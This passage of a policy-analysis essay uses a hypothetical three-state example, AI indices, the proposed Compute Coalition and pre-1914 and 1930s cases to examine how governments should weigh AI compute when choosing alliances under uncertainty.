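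C still has to guess what kind of war it might face. Kitchen recommends war games and other simulations for testing how much an advantage helps in practice. C could run the same war game with and without A's lead in AI and see how often the winner changes, although the players would have to guess how well AI performs in combat.

### What stands between AI and usable power

Tran (2026) calls the gap between having AI resources and using them a conversion problem in *Who Can Change Course?*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a related distinction between a state's ability to innovate and its ability to diffuse innovations through the economy.

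The diffusion of AI is far from complete even in rich countries. In the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Accelerated increase in the use of AI by individuals* (2026). The measure is crude because a firm that uses AI to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to run a factory.

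Analysts also have to choose whether to measure how intensively a state uses a technology or how much of it the state has. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), a ranking from the telecoms news site Fierce Network, gives South Korea 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and China only 166. But China has about two million robots, and it installed 54% of the world's new ones in 2024. For a long war, the total is more informative because it better indicates how much a state can produce.

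Chips also need electricity. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) quote Microsoft's chief executive as saying that power was his company's biggest problem. China is short of chips rather than electricity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it can power every chip it could plausibly make. An estimate based only on chips would therefore overstate American capability relative to China's, while one based only on power stations would understate it.

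A government may also have little authority over the compute on its territory. Private companies own most large AI clusters, according to Stanford HAI. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. It can rent private compute like any other customer. China has more state-backed AI supercomputers than North America (85 versus 41, not accounting for size), but even the Chinese government can struggle to mobilise state-owned firms.

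Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the chips in a private data centre are in use 70% of the time, so a government could take roughly 30% of the capacity without displacing anyone, provided the idle hours came when it needed them. Taking more would be expensive. They estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, and some of the customers it would turn away might be important to the war effort.

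### Net AI resources

An AI version of Beckley's net resources would start with a state's compute and keep only the part it could actually use in a crisis:

Net AI resources = compute × share with power × share the government can redirect × share its forces and industry can put to use

Economists at the OECD estimate AI's effect on productivity in a similar way. They combine the gains from using AI on particular tasks with estimates of how much work is exposed to AI and how many firms will adopt it.

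The table applies the formula to the three states. The compute figures are shares of the three-state total, and the other percentages are invented. A struggles to power its chips and has limited authority over its companies. B's government can redirect almost everything, but its forces are slow to adopt AI.

| | Compute | Has power | Government can redirect | Forces and industry can use | Net AI resources | Share of net total |
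|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 80% | 30% | 50% | 9.0 | 50% |
| B | 15 | 100% | 90% | 40% | 5.4 | 30% |
| C | 10 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 3.6 | 20% |

A's share falls from 75% to 50%, mostly because its government can redirect only 30%. If A passed a law raising that to 60%, its share would rise to 67% without any new chips. An analyst assessing A should therefore examine its emergency laws as well as its chip sales.

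Like Beckley's formula, this one magnifies errors. If an analyst overestimates each of the three percentages by a tenth, the result is 33% too high. Nobody publishes good figures for these percentages, so C should not treat the result as a measurement, but could use the formula to find out which percentage matters most.

Net AI resources are also a better guide to power in a crisis than in a long rivalry. For a rivalry lasting ten years, gross compute is probably the better guide. A would have time to build power stations and train its forces, and it could spend the revenue from selling compute on more chips and better models.

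### Why AI indices disagree

A government could use a published index of national AI strength instead of choosing its own weights, but it would then be relying on the publisher's weights.

The OECD (2026) published its OECD.AI Index in February. The index's five components follow the OECD's policy recommendations to governments. Tran reproduces the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Component | United States | France | Median of 38 countries |
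|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Policy environment | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| International co-operation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, the United States would lead France by 0.12. It would lead by 0.36 if only research counted, and France would be narrowly ahead if only co-operation counted. The OECD says the index is not intended to rank countries and does not measure overall AI readiness. The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China, the country most American allies would want to compare. It is more useful for spotting gaps, such as the merely average American score for jobs and skills.

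Fierce Network ranks China first with 96.0 points, South Korea second with 94.2 and the United States tenth with 88.7. It gives equal weight to governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, productive use of AI, and control over critical systems. The United States is exceptionally strong in AI and compute, but that category makes up only a sixth of the score. The United States rose to third when Fierce Network gave more weight to AI and compute, and fell to eleventh when it gave more weight to physical infrastructure instead.

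Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives almost the opposite picture. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* reports scores of 78.6 for the United States and 36.95 for China. In the contest formula at m = 3, these scores would give the United States a 91% chance against China, while Fierce Network's would give it 44%. Neither result is meaningful, because these scores, like the capability indices, do not measure amounts. Adding them for a coalition is even worse, since Fierce Network's scores would make Sweden and Finland together more than twice as strong as the United States.

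Disagreement between rankings like these two is common. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five leading indices and found an average correlation of only 0.47, which fell to 0.33 when he added two more. Across the seven, the United States' rank varied by four places, China's by 31 and India's by 61. China ranks second in indices that track research and business, but much lower in those that assess whether a government could adopt AI or cope with its effects. Leaving something out of an index gives it a weight of zero, so much of this disagreement is also about weights. The choice of data matters too, because the average correlation was only 0.58 even among the parts of the indices that measure innovation and research.

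The weights are judgment calls. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), which compares the United States with Chinese regions, gives industry and the economy a weight of 20% and technical performance 15%. Swapping the two would be no harder to defend. An audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) found that its rankings were sensitive to the weights and to the method of combining scores, particularly in the middle of the table. Most of a government's potential partners would rank there.

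Choosing weights statistically doesn't solve the problem. WITSA (2026), a technology industry association, found that the formation of AI companies was the capability most closely tied to a country's overall standing in WITSA's index, but this isn't evidence about which countries would prevail in a conflict.

Indices can also change what governments do. Levy Yeyati warns that governments may publish strategies or chase patents to climb the rankings. Kitchen makes a similar point about the Vietnam War, when American commanders measured success by enemy body counts. The best published tools for an alliance decision let users set the weights themselves, as Stanford HAI's tool does, according to its *Global AI Power Rankings*.

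### Thresholds instead of a score

In the example, C can set the weights itself. Suppose that GDP represents every kind of power except AI, and compute represents AI. If compute has weight w, A's share of total power is

42.9% × (1 − w) + 75% × w

When w exceeds 22%, A has more than half the total, so B and C together cannot match it. If B has secretly doubled its compute, A's share of total compute falls to 65% and the threshold for w rises to 32%. The table shows three other cases.

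| Assumption about compute | A's share of compute | A passes half the total if compute's weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 75% | 22% |
| B has secretly doubled its compute | 65% | 32% |
| C loses all its compute | 83% | 18% |
| Net AI resources | 50% | Never |
| Net AI resources, with A able to redirect 60% | 67% | 30% |

C's analysts should give its leaders these thresholds instead of a single score for each state. One official might give compute a weight of 5% and another 15%, but both would conclude that B and C can match A, so they would not need to agree on the weight. Analysts can also use the thresholds to judge which secrets are worth discovering. B's hidden compute changes the answer only for someone who would give compute a weight between 22% and 32%.

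The thresholds are the same at every value of m, because equally strong sides have equal chances however decisive the contest is. But at a threshold, each side has only an even chance. For C to have a 60% chance of winning at m = 3, compute's weight would have to stay below 12%. The method of combining the figures matters less here. Multiplying the weighted figures instead of adding them penalises a state for being weak in one of them, but it lowers the 22% threshold only to 21%.

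The measure used for everything except AI matters much more. By net resources, A has more than half the total whatever weight compute gets. By CINC, B has more than half if compute's weight is below 15%, and A has more than half if it is above 52%. Between those weights no state has more than half, so any two together can match the third. If the Correlates of War Project added compute to CINC as a seventh indicator with equal weight, compute would count for 14% and B would keep 50.2% of the total. C therefore needs a threshold for each measure it takes seriously.

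Model capability and automated research don't fit into this calculation, because they are measured as leads in months and the calculation uses shares. C's analysts should report them alongside the thresholds, as reasons to give A's compute more or less weight.

### Adding up a coalition

So far the example has added B's resources to C's as if one government controlled them all. That is reasonable for only some resources.

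A coalition that shares its models has at most the capability of its best model, not the sum of its models' capabilities. If B and C each have a model that can do the same things, together they can still do only those things.

Allies' compute adds up unless they duplicate each other's work. Suppose that training a leading model takes 8 units of compute, and that B has 15 units and C has 10. If each trains its own model, they have 9 units left between them to run the models, compared with 17 if they train one together. But sharing requires trust, since C would depend on a model that B could copy, alter or withhold.

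An ally may also commit only part of its resources. By GDP alone, B must contribute at least 58% of its resources for B and C together to match A. If compute has a weight of 10%, B must contribute 76%. B may have good reasons to contribute less, such as another border to guard, or it may hope that C will do most of the fighting. If B might not join the fight, C should average its chances of winning with and without B, weighted by how likely B is to join. At m = 3 and by GDP alone, C has a 70% chance of winning with B and a 13% chance without it. If B is 80% likely to keep its promise, C's overall chance is 59%.

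Dependence on the opponent can weaken a coalition even more. If A's companies run C's data centres, C could lose its compute soon after joining B, which is why the table includes that case. Switching to another supplier in advance would be slow. Tran notes that leaving a cloud provider may require a government to rewrite applications, transfer large amounts of data and retrain staff. If allies all rely on one supplier, a single cut-off would hit all of them, and their separate totals would not show this shared weakness.

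A coalition can also be stronger than the sum of its members when each has something the other lacks. Suppose A has chips that need 10 gigawatts but only 6 gigawatts of power, while C has chips that need 2 gigawatts and 8 gigawatts of power. Separately, they can run 8 gigawatts of chips in total (6 in A and 2 in C), but together they can run all 12. Talent could have the same effect if one state has the researchers and another has the data centres.

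C can get this gain only by joining A, because B is also short of chips and has few to put in C's data centres. When chips are the scarcest input, partnerships with the state that has most of the chips will tend to gain the most, which gives weaker states a reason to bandwagon.

### The Compute Coalition as a test

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of this kind. They argue that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should lead a loose network of democracies that pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains.

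Adding up compute does little to support their case. By their figures, the United States has three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute and the European Union has less than 5%, so combining the two hardly changes the balance with China. Their argument has to rest on what allies could add to American chips.

Electricity seems to be the clearest example. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023 and the United States about 4,300. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that adding major allies changes the comparison substantially, and that adding India, with 1,900 terawatt-hours, puts the coalition well ahead. But India is not a treaty ally of the United States. Homes and factories also already use most of this power, so spare capacity matters more than total generation, and the coalition might find much of it without new members. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that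 the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their demand 1% of the time. They also cite a forecast that AI data centres worldwide will need a little over 100 gigawatts by 2030.

Allied power would also take years to become useful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The coalition could therefore help in a decade-long rivalry but would add little in a crisis next year. Their estimates don't cover China, so we can't tell from them whether the coalition would build faster than its main rival.

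The supply chain is a stronger argument. Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips. The United States could not quickly replace either. But these countries already sell to American companies, so an analyst should count only what the coalition would add to existing trade. That might be a promise to keep supplying one another in a crisis, or joint investment in areas where China dominates, such as processing critical minerals.

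The proposal is weakest on access and commitment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that hosting an American company's data centre doesn't automatically give a country control of the models there, and that a foreign provider might cut off access in a crisis. They call allied worries about American reliability understandable but consider American technology indispensable. But if allies have no alternative, the United States has less reason to guarantee them anything. Allies have some leverage, since they could withhold chipmaking equipment or shut down data centres on their own soil. As one remedy, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest export rules, perhaps negotiated with allies, that would give members preferential access to chips.

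The United States and Germany would therefore estimate the coalition's strength differently. The United States could count its own compute plus whatever its allies add, while Germany could count its own plus only the American compute it could be confident of using. Without a firm agreement, that might be very little.

A country that joined this coalition would be bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, but balancing by Walt's if it saw China as the greater threat. Either way, it should compare the offer with its alternatives. France and the United Arab Emirates are already pursuing a joint data centre venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister has called for coalitions of middle powers. Such groups would have far less compute than this coalition, but their members might have a stronger claim to use it.

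## Choosing a coalition when the estimate may be wrong

Because the estimates give C only a range of odds, it needs to weigh how likely each estimate is to be right and how harmful each mistake would be. In the example, C should join B if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that AI adds nothing to A's power. Governments made similar choices before both world wars, often after misjudging the strength of an enemy or a partner.

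### Four mistakes

The most harmful mistake is to misjudge which state is the greater threat. Suppose GDP is the right measure of power, but C relies on CINC and joins A against B. At m = 3, B would have a 34% chance of winning against A alone, but only 12% against A and C together. If A later turned on C, C would have to fight alone, with a 13% chance of winning, because it had helped defeat the only state that could have joined it against A.

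C could also identify the right enemy but join a coalition that is too weak, and share in its defeat. Or it could stay out of a coalition that would have succeeded with its help. Governments tend to stay out when they overrate their enemy, and also when they overrate their potential partners, because then they expect the partners to manage without them.

A coalition can also take in members it doesn't need. This is usually better than losing, but every ally expects something in return and may draw the others into its disputes.

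### Why poor information makes coalitions larger

The political scientist William Riker offered an explanation for oversized coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His argument starts from a rule quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*. In contests where the winners gain exactly what the losers lose and players can pay one another to join, players who are all rational and have perfect information form only coalitions just large enough to win. An unneeded member would take a share of the prize without making victory more likely.

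Real players lack perfect information, so Riker expected them to build coalitions as large as they believe will ensure victory. The less they know about the other side, the larger the coalition they will build. A coalition that knows its opponent has 50 units of power needs only slightly more than 50. If it knows only that the opponent has between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely, it needs 58 to be 90% sure of being stronger. If the range is 30 to 70, it needs 66. In both cases, the coalition will be larger than necessary nine times out of ten.

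Butterworth (1971) found a difficulty in Riker's mathematical derivation of the rule. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, replied that Butterworth had left out something important, and that the rule holds under at least one reasonable theory of how such games end.

Riker's assumptions are a bigger problem for anyone applying the rule to military alliances. Wars destroy wealth, so the winners rarely gain all that the losers lose, and no coalition is large enough to be certain of victory. In the contest formula, every extra member improves the odds a little, so the existing members have to judge whether the improvement is worth what they give up for it.

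Poor information still raises the share of the prize that B and C should be willing to offer an ally. Suppose a fourth state, D, has a tenth as much power as A, B and C combined, and offers to join B and C for a share of whatever they win. If AI adds nothing to power, D raises the coalition's chance at m = 3 from 70% to 79%, so B and C gain by admitting D for up to 11% of the prize. If compute makes up 40% of power, D raises the chance from 33% to 48% and is worth up to 30%. If B and C think the two cases are equally likely, they should offer up to about 19%. If they give that much and AI turns out to add nothing, they will have given D more than the 11% its help was worth.

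### How governments judged power before 1914

Friedberg (1988), in *The Weary Titan*, used archives to study how British leaders responded to their country's relative decline in industrial, financial, naval and military power between 1895 and 1905. Officials relied on simple indicators that were often misleading. Rose's (1998) review of this research, *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, adds that different parts of the government made their own assessments and often favoured a number because it was familiar or easy to grasp. Their views changed gradually, though faster in crises, and some of their policies ignored serious weaknesses. A government today could make the same mistake if its trade ministry counted chips, its intelligence service compared model scores and nobody combined the two.

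Opinions of Russia changed much more sharply. Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, used diplomats' dispatches, military reports and memoirs to establish what European governments thought of Russian strength before the First World War. German leaders dismissed Russia as a military power after Japan defeated it in 1905, but they were alarmed by 1914. Roads to the Great War (2021), a history blog, reprints a passage from Wohlforth in which Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, tells an official that Russia will finish arming in two or three years. Moltke did not know how Germany could deal with its enemies after that, and recommended an early war while it was "still more or less a match" for them.

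The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told a colleague that even with French support, Russia would be clearly inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or perhaps 1918. Moltke expected the balance to shift at roughly the same time, but he rated the present strength of Russia and its allies more highly. Germany's later victory over Russia suggests that Sukhomlinov was closer to the truth. Austria-Hungary underestimated Russia. Its acting chief of staff thought it had a reasonable chance even if it fought Russia alone, so two close allies were planning for the same enemy with very different estimates of its strength.

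Statistical indices did not capture these changes of opinion. One study based on Correlates of War data found the great powers in balance in 1905 and the balance upset by 1910. According to Wohlforth, contemporaries saw the reverse, with the greatest imbalance in 1905 and the first signs of recovery in 1910. An index that gives Russia 18% of world power on the eve of the war also makes power look unusually evenly spread. Lowering Russia's share to 10% and giving the difference to Germany raises the index's measure of concentration from 0.208, close to its lowest value, to 0.244, near the average of 0.250. A widely discussed finding that evenly spread power led to war in the twentieth century depends heavily on figures like this one.

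Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, tried to model how such opinions form. They adjusted data on national capabilities from 1871 to 1914 for known biases. People stick close to their previous estimate, accept good news about themselves more readily than bad, and update their view of their own country more often than their view of others. A major crisis can make them form a new estimate from scratch. The adjusted scores matched German diplomatic documents better than the raw data did, especially on when Germany thought it had caught up with Britain and why Russia's recovery caused such anxiety. The test covered one country in one period, so the model may not work as well elsewhere. But it suggests that C's view of A is probably out of date in quiet years and may swing too far after a shock, such as the release of a surprisingly strong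 model.

Beliefs about the ease of attack affected what governments did with these estimates. Christensen and Snyder describe how, from about 1911, Russian planners expected the first battles between France and Germany to settle the war in the west. If France fell quickly, Russia would face Germany without it. So in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and the Germans destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. France had become just as dependent on Russia. It had given Russia only weak support in a Balkan crisis in 1909, but in 1912 Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré promised that France would go to war if Russia did. Britain, protected by the Channel and the world's strongest fleet, felt safer and initially committed only about four divisions.

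### Overrated partners and enemies in the 1930s

Stalin stayed out of a coalition with Britain and France partly because he overestimated their strength. In a speech in March 1939, he called the democracies "unquestionably stronger" than Germany, economically and militarily. He expected Britain and France to hold out for a long time and wear Germany down while the Soviet Union kept its strength. When France collapsed in 1940, according to his successor Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin asked whether the French could not have put up any resistance at all. Christensen and Snyder think that if Stalin had known Germany could conquer France in a month, he would probably have attacked Germany from the east at the same time, as Russia did in 1914.

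France erred in the other direction when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936. Ivan Savic and Zachary Shirkey describe the decision in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*. General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French General Staff, overestimated German strength and left the Polish and Czechoslovak divisions out of the comparison. He also insisted that any response would require full mobilisation. France did have real weaknesses, as only 195,000 of its 651,000 soldiers were properly trained. The cabinet decided not to act.

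Counting the Polish and Czechoslovak divisions in full would also have been wrong. Neither country had much reason to fight unless France attacked, so the coalition's strength depended on what France decided. Similarly, if B would fight only alongside C, C can't judge the coalition's strength by asking what B would do alone.

Savic and Shirkey conclude that doubts about a rival's strength are harder to deal with than doubts about its intentions. If governments know how strong the rival is, they can form a coalition of the right size and wait to see what the rival does. If they know only that it is hostile, they can't tell how large the coalition has to be. Savic and Shirkey derive this from a formal model and illustrate it with the 1930s. Their conclusion is a good reason to study power, but C would still waste its effort if it accurately measured a state that had no hostile intentions toward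 it.

*Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940* (Christensen, 1997) extends the argument about attack and defence to a longer period. Rose reports Christensen's view that European leaders often misread both the distribution of power and whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. These errors can reinforce each other, because a government that overrates its partner's army and also thinks defence is easy has two reasons to leave that partner to fight alone.

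Leaders sometimes chose a policy first and then used an estimate to justify it, so correcting the estimate would not have changed the policy. In September 1938, Gamelin told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be a slow, bloody campaign, "a modernized Somme". But he assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would succeed. Christensen and Snyder admit that French claims about the strength of the defence were often an excuse for leaving the fighting to others.

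### What these cases cannot prove

Scholars chose to study the two world wars because alliances failed to keep the peace before them. This makes it hard to tell whether misjudged power caused the failures. Suppose leaders misjudge power in eight out of ten decisions, whether or not those decisions turn out well. A historian would then have a 64% chance of finding misjudgments before both wars, even if the misjudgments had nothing to do with the outcome. To rule this out, historians would have to study peaceful periods in the same detail. Christensen and Snyder call for research on peaceful periods and mention the 1880s, when Germany attacked nobody because each of its opponents looked too well defended.

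For the same reason, the cases can't show how often governments choose the wrong coalition, or whether overrating an enemy is more common than underrating it. The two wars also aren't independent. The leaders of the 1930s trusted defence so much partly because they remembered the trenches.

Different theories can also explain the same failure. Neither Britain nor France stopped Hitler in 1936 or 1938. Christensen and Snyder say the two countries passed the buck to other states, while Savic and Shirkey say they mainly put off the problem until they had rearmed. Governments may also have avoided firm alliances because they blamed alliances for the First World War. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence for this but say they did not look for it closely.

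The cases are better evidence about how a decision came about. Russia changed its plans after its expectations about the western front changed, which is the order the theory requires. Britain had the safest position in 1914 and made the most limited commitment, which also fits the theory. So the cases make it plausible that estimates of power can change alliances, but they don't show how large the effect is.

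### C's decision

C may join B against A or stay neutral. Winning is worth 100 to C, losing 0 and neutrality 50. C considers two possible values for w, the weight of compute in national power. Either w is 0, meaning AI adds nothing, or it is 0.4. GDP represents all other sources of power, and m is 3.

| | AI adds nothing (w = 0) | Compute is 40% of power (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining B | 70.3 | 33.4 |
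| Value of staying neutral | 50 | 50 |
| Better choice | Join | Stay neutral |
| Cost of the wrong choice | 20.3 | 16.6 |

If C joins when it should have stayed out, it loses about 17. If it stays out when it should have joined, it loses about 20. Because staying out wrongly costs slightly more, C should join even if it thinks AI is a little more likely to matter than not. If q is the probability that w is 0, joining is worth

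70.3q + 33.4(1 − q)

This is more than 50 when q is above 45%.

At even odds, joining is worth 51.9, only slightly more than neutrality. If C could learn the truth before choosing, it would join in the first case and stay neutral in the second, for an average of 60.2. Learning the truth is therefore worth about 8. If C were 90% sure that AI adds nothing, learning the truth would be worth less than 2, because it would seldom change C's decision.

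No study will be perfectly accurate, but an imperfect one can still help C. At even odds, a study that is right 80% of the time is worth about 5, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth about 1. A study that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because C would join whatever it found. Even a finding that AI matters would leave a 45% chance that AI adds nothing, which is just enough to justify joining.

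At m = 1, joining is worth 57 in the first case and 44 in the second. C then loses about 6 if it joins when it should have stayed out, and about 7 if it stays out when it should have joined. If the two cases are equally likely, knowing which one is true is worth about 3. C needs almost the same confidence to join as before, but it would lose less from a mistake. Since the record of past wars fits an m closer to 1 than to 3, the larger figures for m = 3 may overstate what C should spend on better estimates.

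Other assumptions affect the decision far more than m does.

| Assumption | C should join if the probability that AI adds nothing exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 45% |
| m = 1 | 44% |
| Neutrality is worth 40 | 18% |
| Neutrality is worth 60 | 72% |
| B is only 80% likely to fight | 72% |

The value of neutrality depends on what A intends to do to a neutral C, and it can change over time. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects America's Asian allies to have less room to keep their options open as the US-China rivalry continues. If C's options narrowed in the same way, C should be more willing to join B, even without new information about power.

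The last row assumes that C would face A alone if B failed to fight. A one-in-five chance that B fails to fight raises the confidence C needs from 45% to 72%. C could therefore gain as much from a firmer promise by B as from a better estimate of AI capability.

### A procedure for deciding

C's analysts should start by repeating the calculation with several measures. If AI adds nothing, the GDP result supports joining B, but the net resources result supports neutrality because it gives B and C only a 3% chance of winning. Under CINC, B is the state to fear. An average would hide this disagreement, so the analysts should report each result with the choice it supports.

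Next, they should find the points at which the decision changes. It changes when the weight of compute reaches 22%, where A passes half of total power. It also changes if C thinks there is more than a 30% chance that net resources, rather than GDP, is the right measure. In that case C should stay neutral, even if AI adds nothing.

The analysts can then decide what to study. Suppose C is sure that AI adds nothing but thinks GDP and net resources are equally likely to be right. Learning which is right would be worth about 10, compared with about 8 for learning whether AI matters in the original example. C should therefore not spend its whole research budget on AI just because AI is the newest part of the problem. C also has to consider which questions research can answer. Past wars between two states can't settle the choice between GDP and net resources, though war games might help. C can test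 B's reliability more easily, by asking B to station troops on C's territory or put chips in a shared data centre and seeing whether B agrees.

C's leaders should write down in advance which findings would change their decision. Gamelin could give two audiences opposite forecasts partly because nobody held him to either one. If C's leaders have already agreed to stay neutral when compute's weight exceeds 22%, an official who wants the alliance has to argue openly about the weight or the threshold.

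Where possible, C should prefer a commitment it can revise. If C could sign a pact with B now and leave without penalty if it later learned that AI matters, the pact would be worth 60 at even odds, compared with 52 for one it can't leave. In practice, C might begin with joint planning and shared intelligence and agree on mutual defence later, or sign for a fixed term.

An exit clause also gives B a reason to doubt C, so B may prepare less or make its own deal with A. In the example, the clause is worth having only if B remains at least 71% likely to fight when C needs help. A flexible pact may also do less to deter A. But a rigid promise can be dangerous too. France's promise to Russia in 1912 tied France to a quarrel in the Balkans over which it had little control.

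C should also set dates for reviewing the decision. If Tessman and colleagues are right, officials will otherwise keep adjusting an old estimate until a crisis forces them to replace it. At each review, at least one team should make a new estimate without seeing the previous one. Population and GDP change slowly enough for a yearly review. Every three to six months seems more sensible for compute and model capability, because leads are now only a few months long. Some events, such as a law that lets A's government take over private data centres, should trigger an immediate review.

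### When waiting is the mistake

Reviews and revisable commitments tempt governments to put off the decision. Savic and Shirkey argue that governments facing a rising power are more likely to leave the problem for later than to leave it to another state. Britain and France hoped that rearmament would leave them better able to confront Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

The balance on land moved against them instead. In September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to overcome Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions. Christensen and Snyder calculate that France would then have had a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany had eight divisions available and 517 bunkers. A year later Germany had 35 divisions and 11,283 bunkers there, and had taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry. Britain used the time to strengthen its air defences, and by mid-1939 Chamberlain thought a German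 air attack would probably fail, but the coalition had lost Czechoslovakia, one of its strongest potential members.

C could lose its chance in a similar way if A's lead in AI grew quickly. Suppose C can wait a year and learn whether AI matters. If nothing else changed, waiting would be worth 60 at even odds, compared with 52 for joining now. But suppose that in the favourable case, AI's weight rose from 0 to 18% during the year as A's forces began to use it. The coalition's chance would fall from 70% to 54%, and waiting would be worth no more than joining now. If the weight rose further, C would do better to join now.

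This comparison assumes that joining now secures today's odds, but signing early is not enough to do that. If war came a year later, the coalition would have a 54% chance of winning whether C had signed early or late. Joining early helps if the members use the time, for example by building shared data centres, adopting AI faster or negotiating limits with A while A still has reason to agree. C therefore needs to know what B would do with the extra year. If B has no such plans, C loses little by waiting.

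A coalition could also attack before the balance shifts, while its odds are better, as Moltke recommended in 1914. His fear of Russia's future strength was not absurd, but Germany chose a war against several great powers on the basis of a forecast, and lost. A coalition that expects A's lead to become unmatchable could make the same mistake. Forecasts of when research will be automated have shifted by a year or more within a few months. That uncertainty is a good reason to speed up joint preparations, but such forecasts are a poor basis for starting a war.
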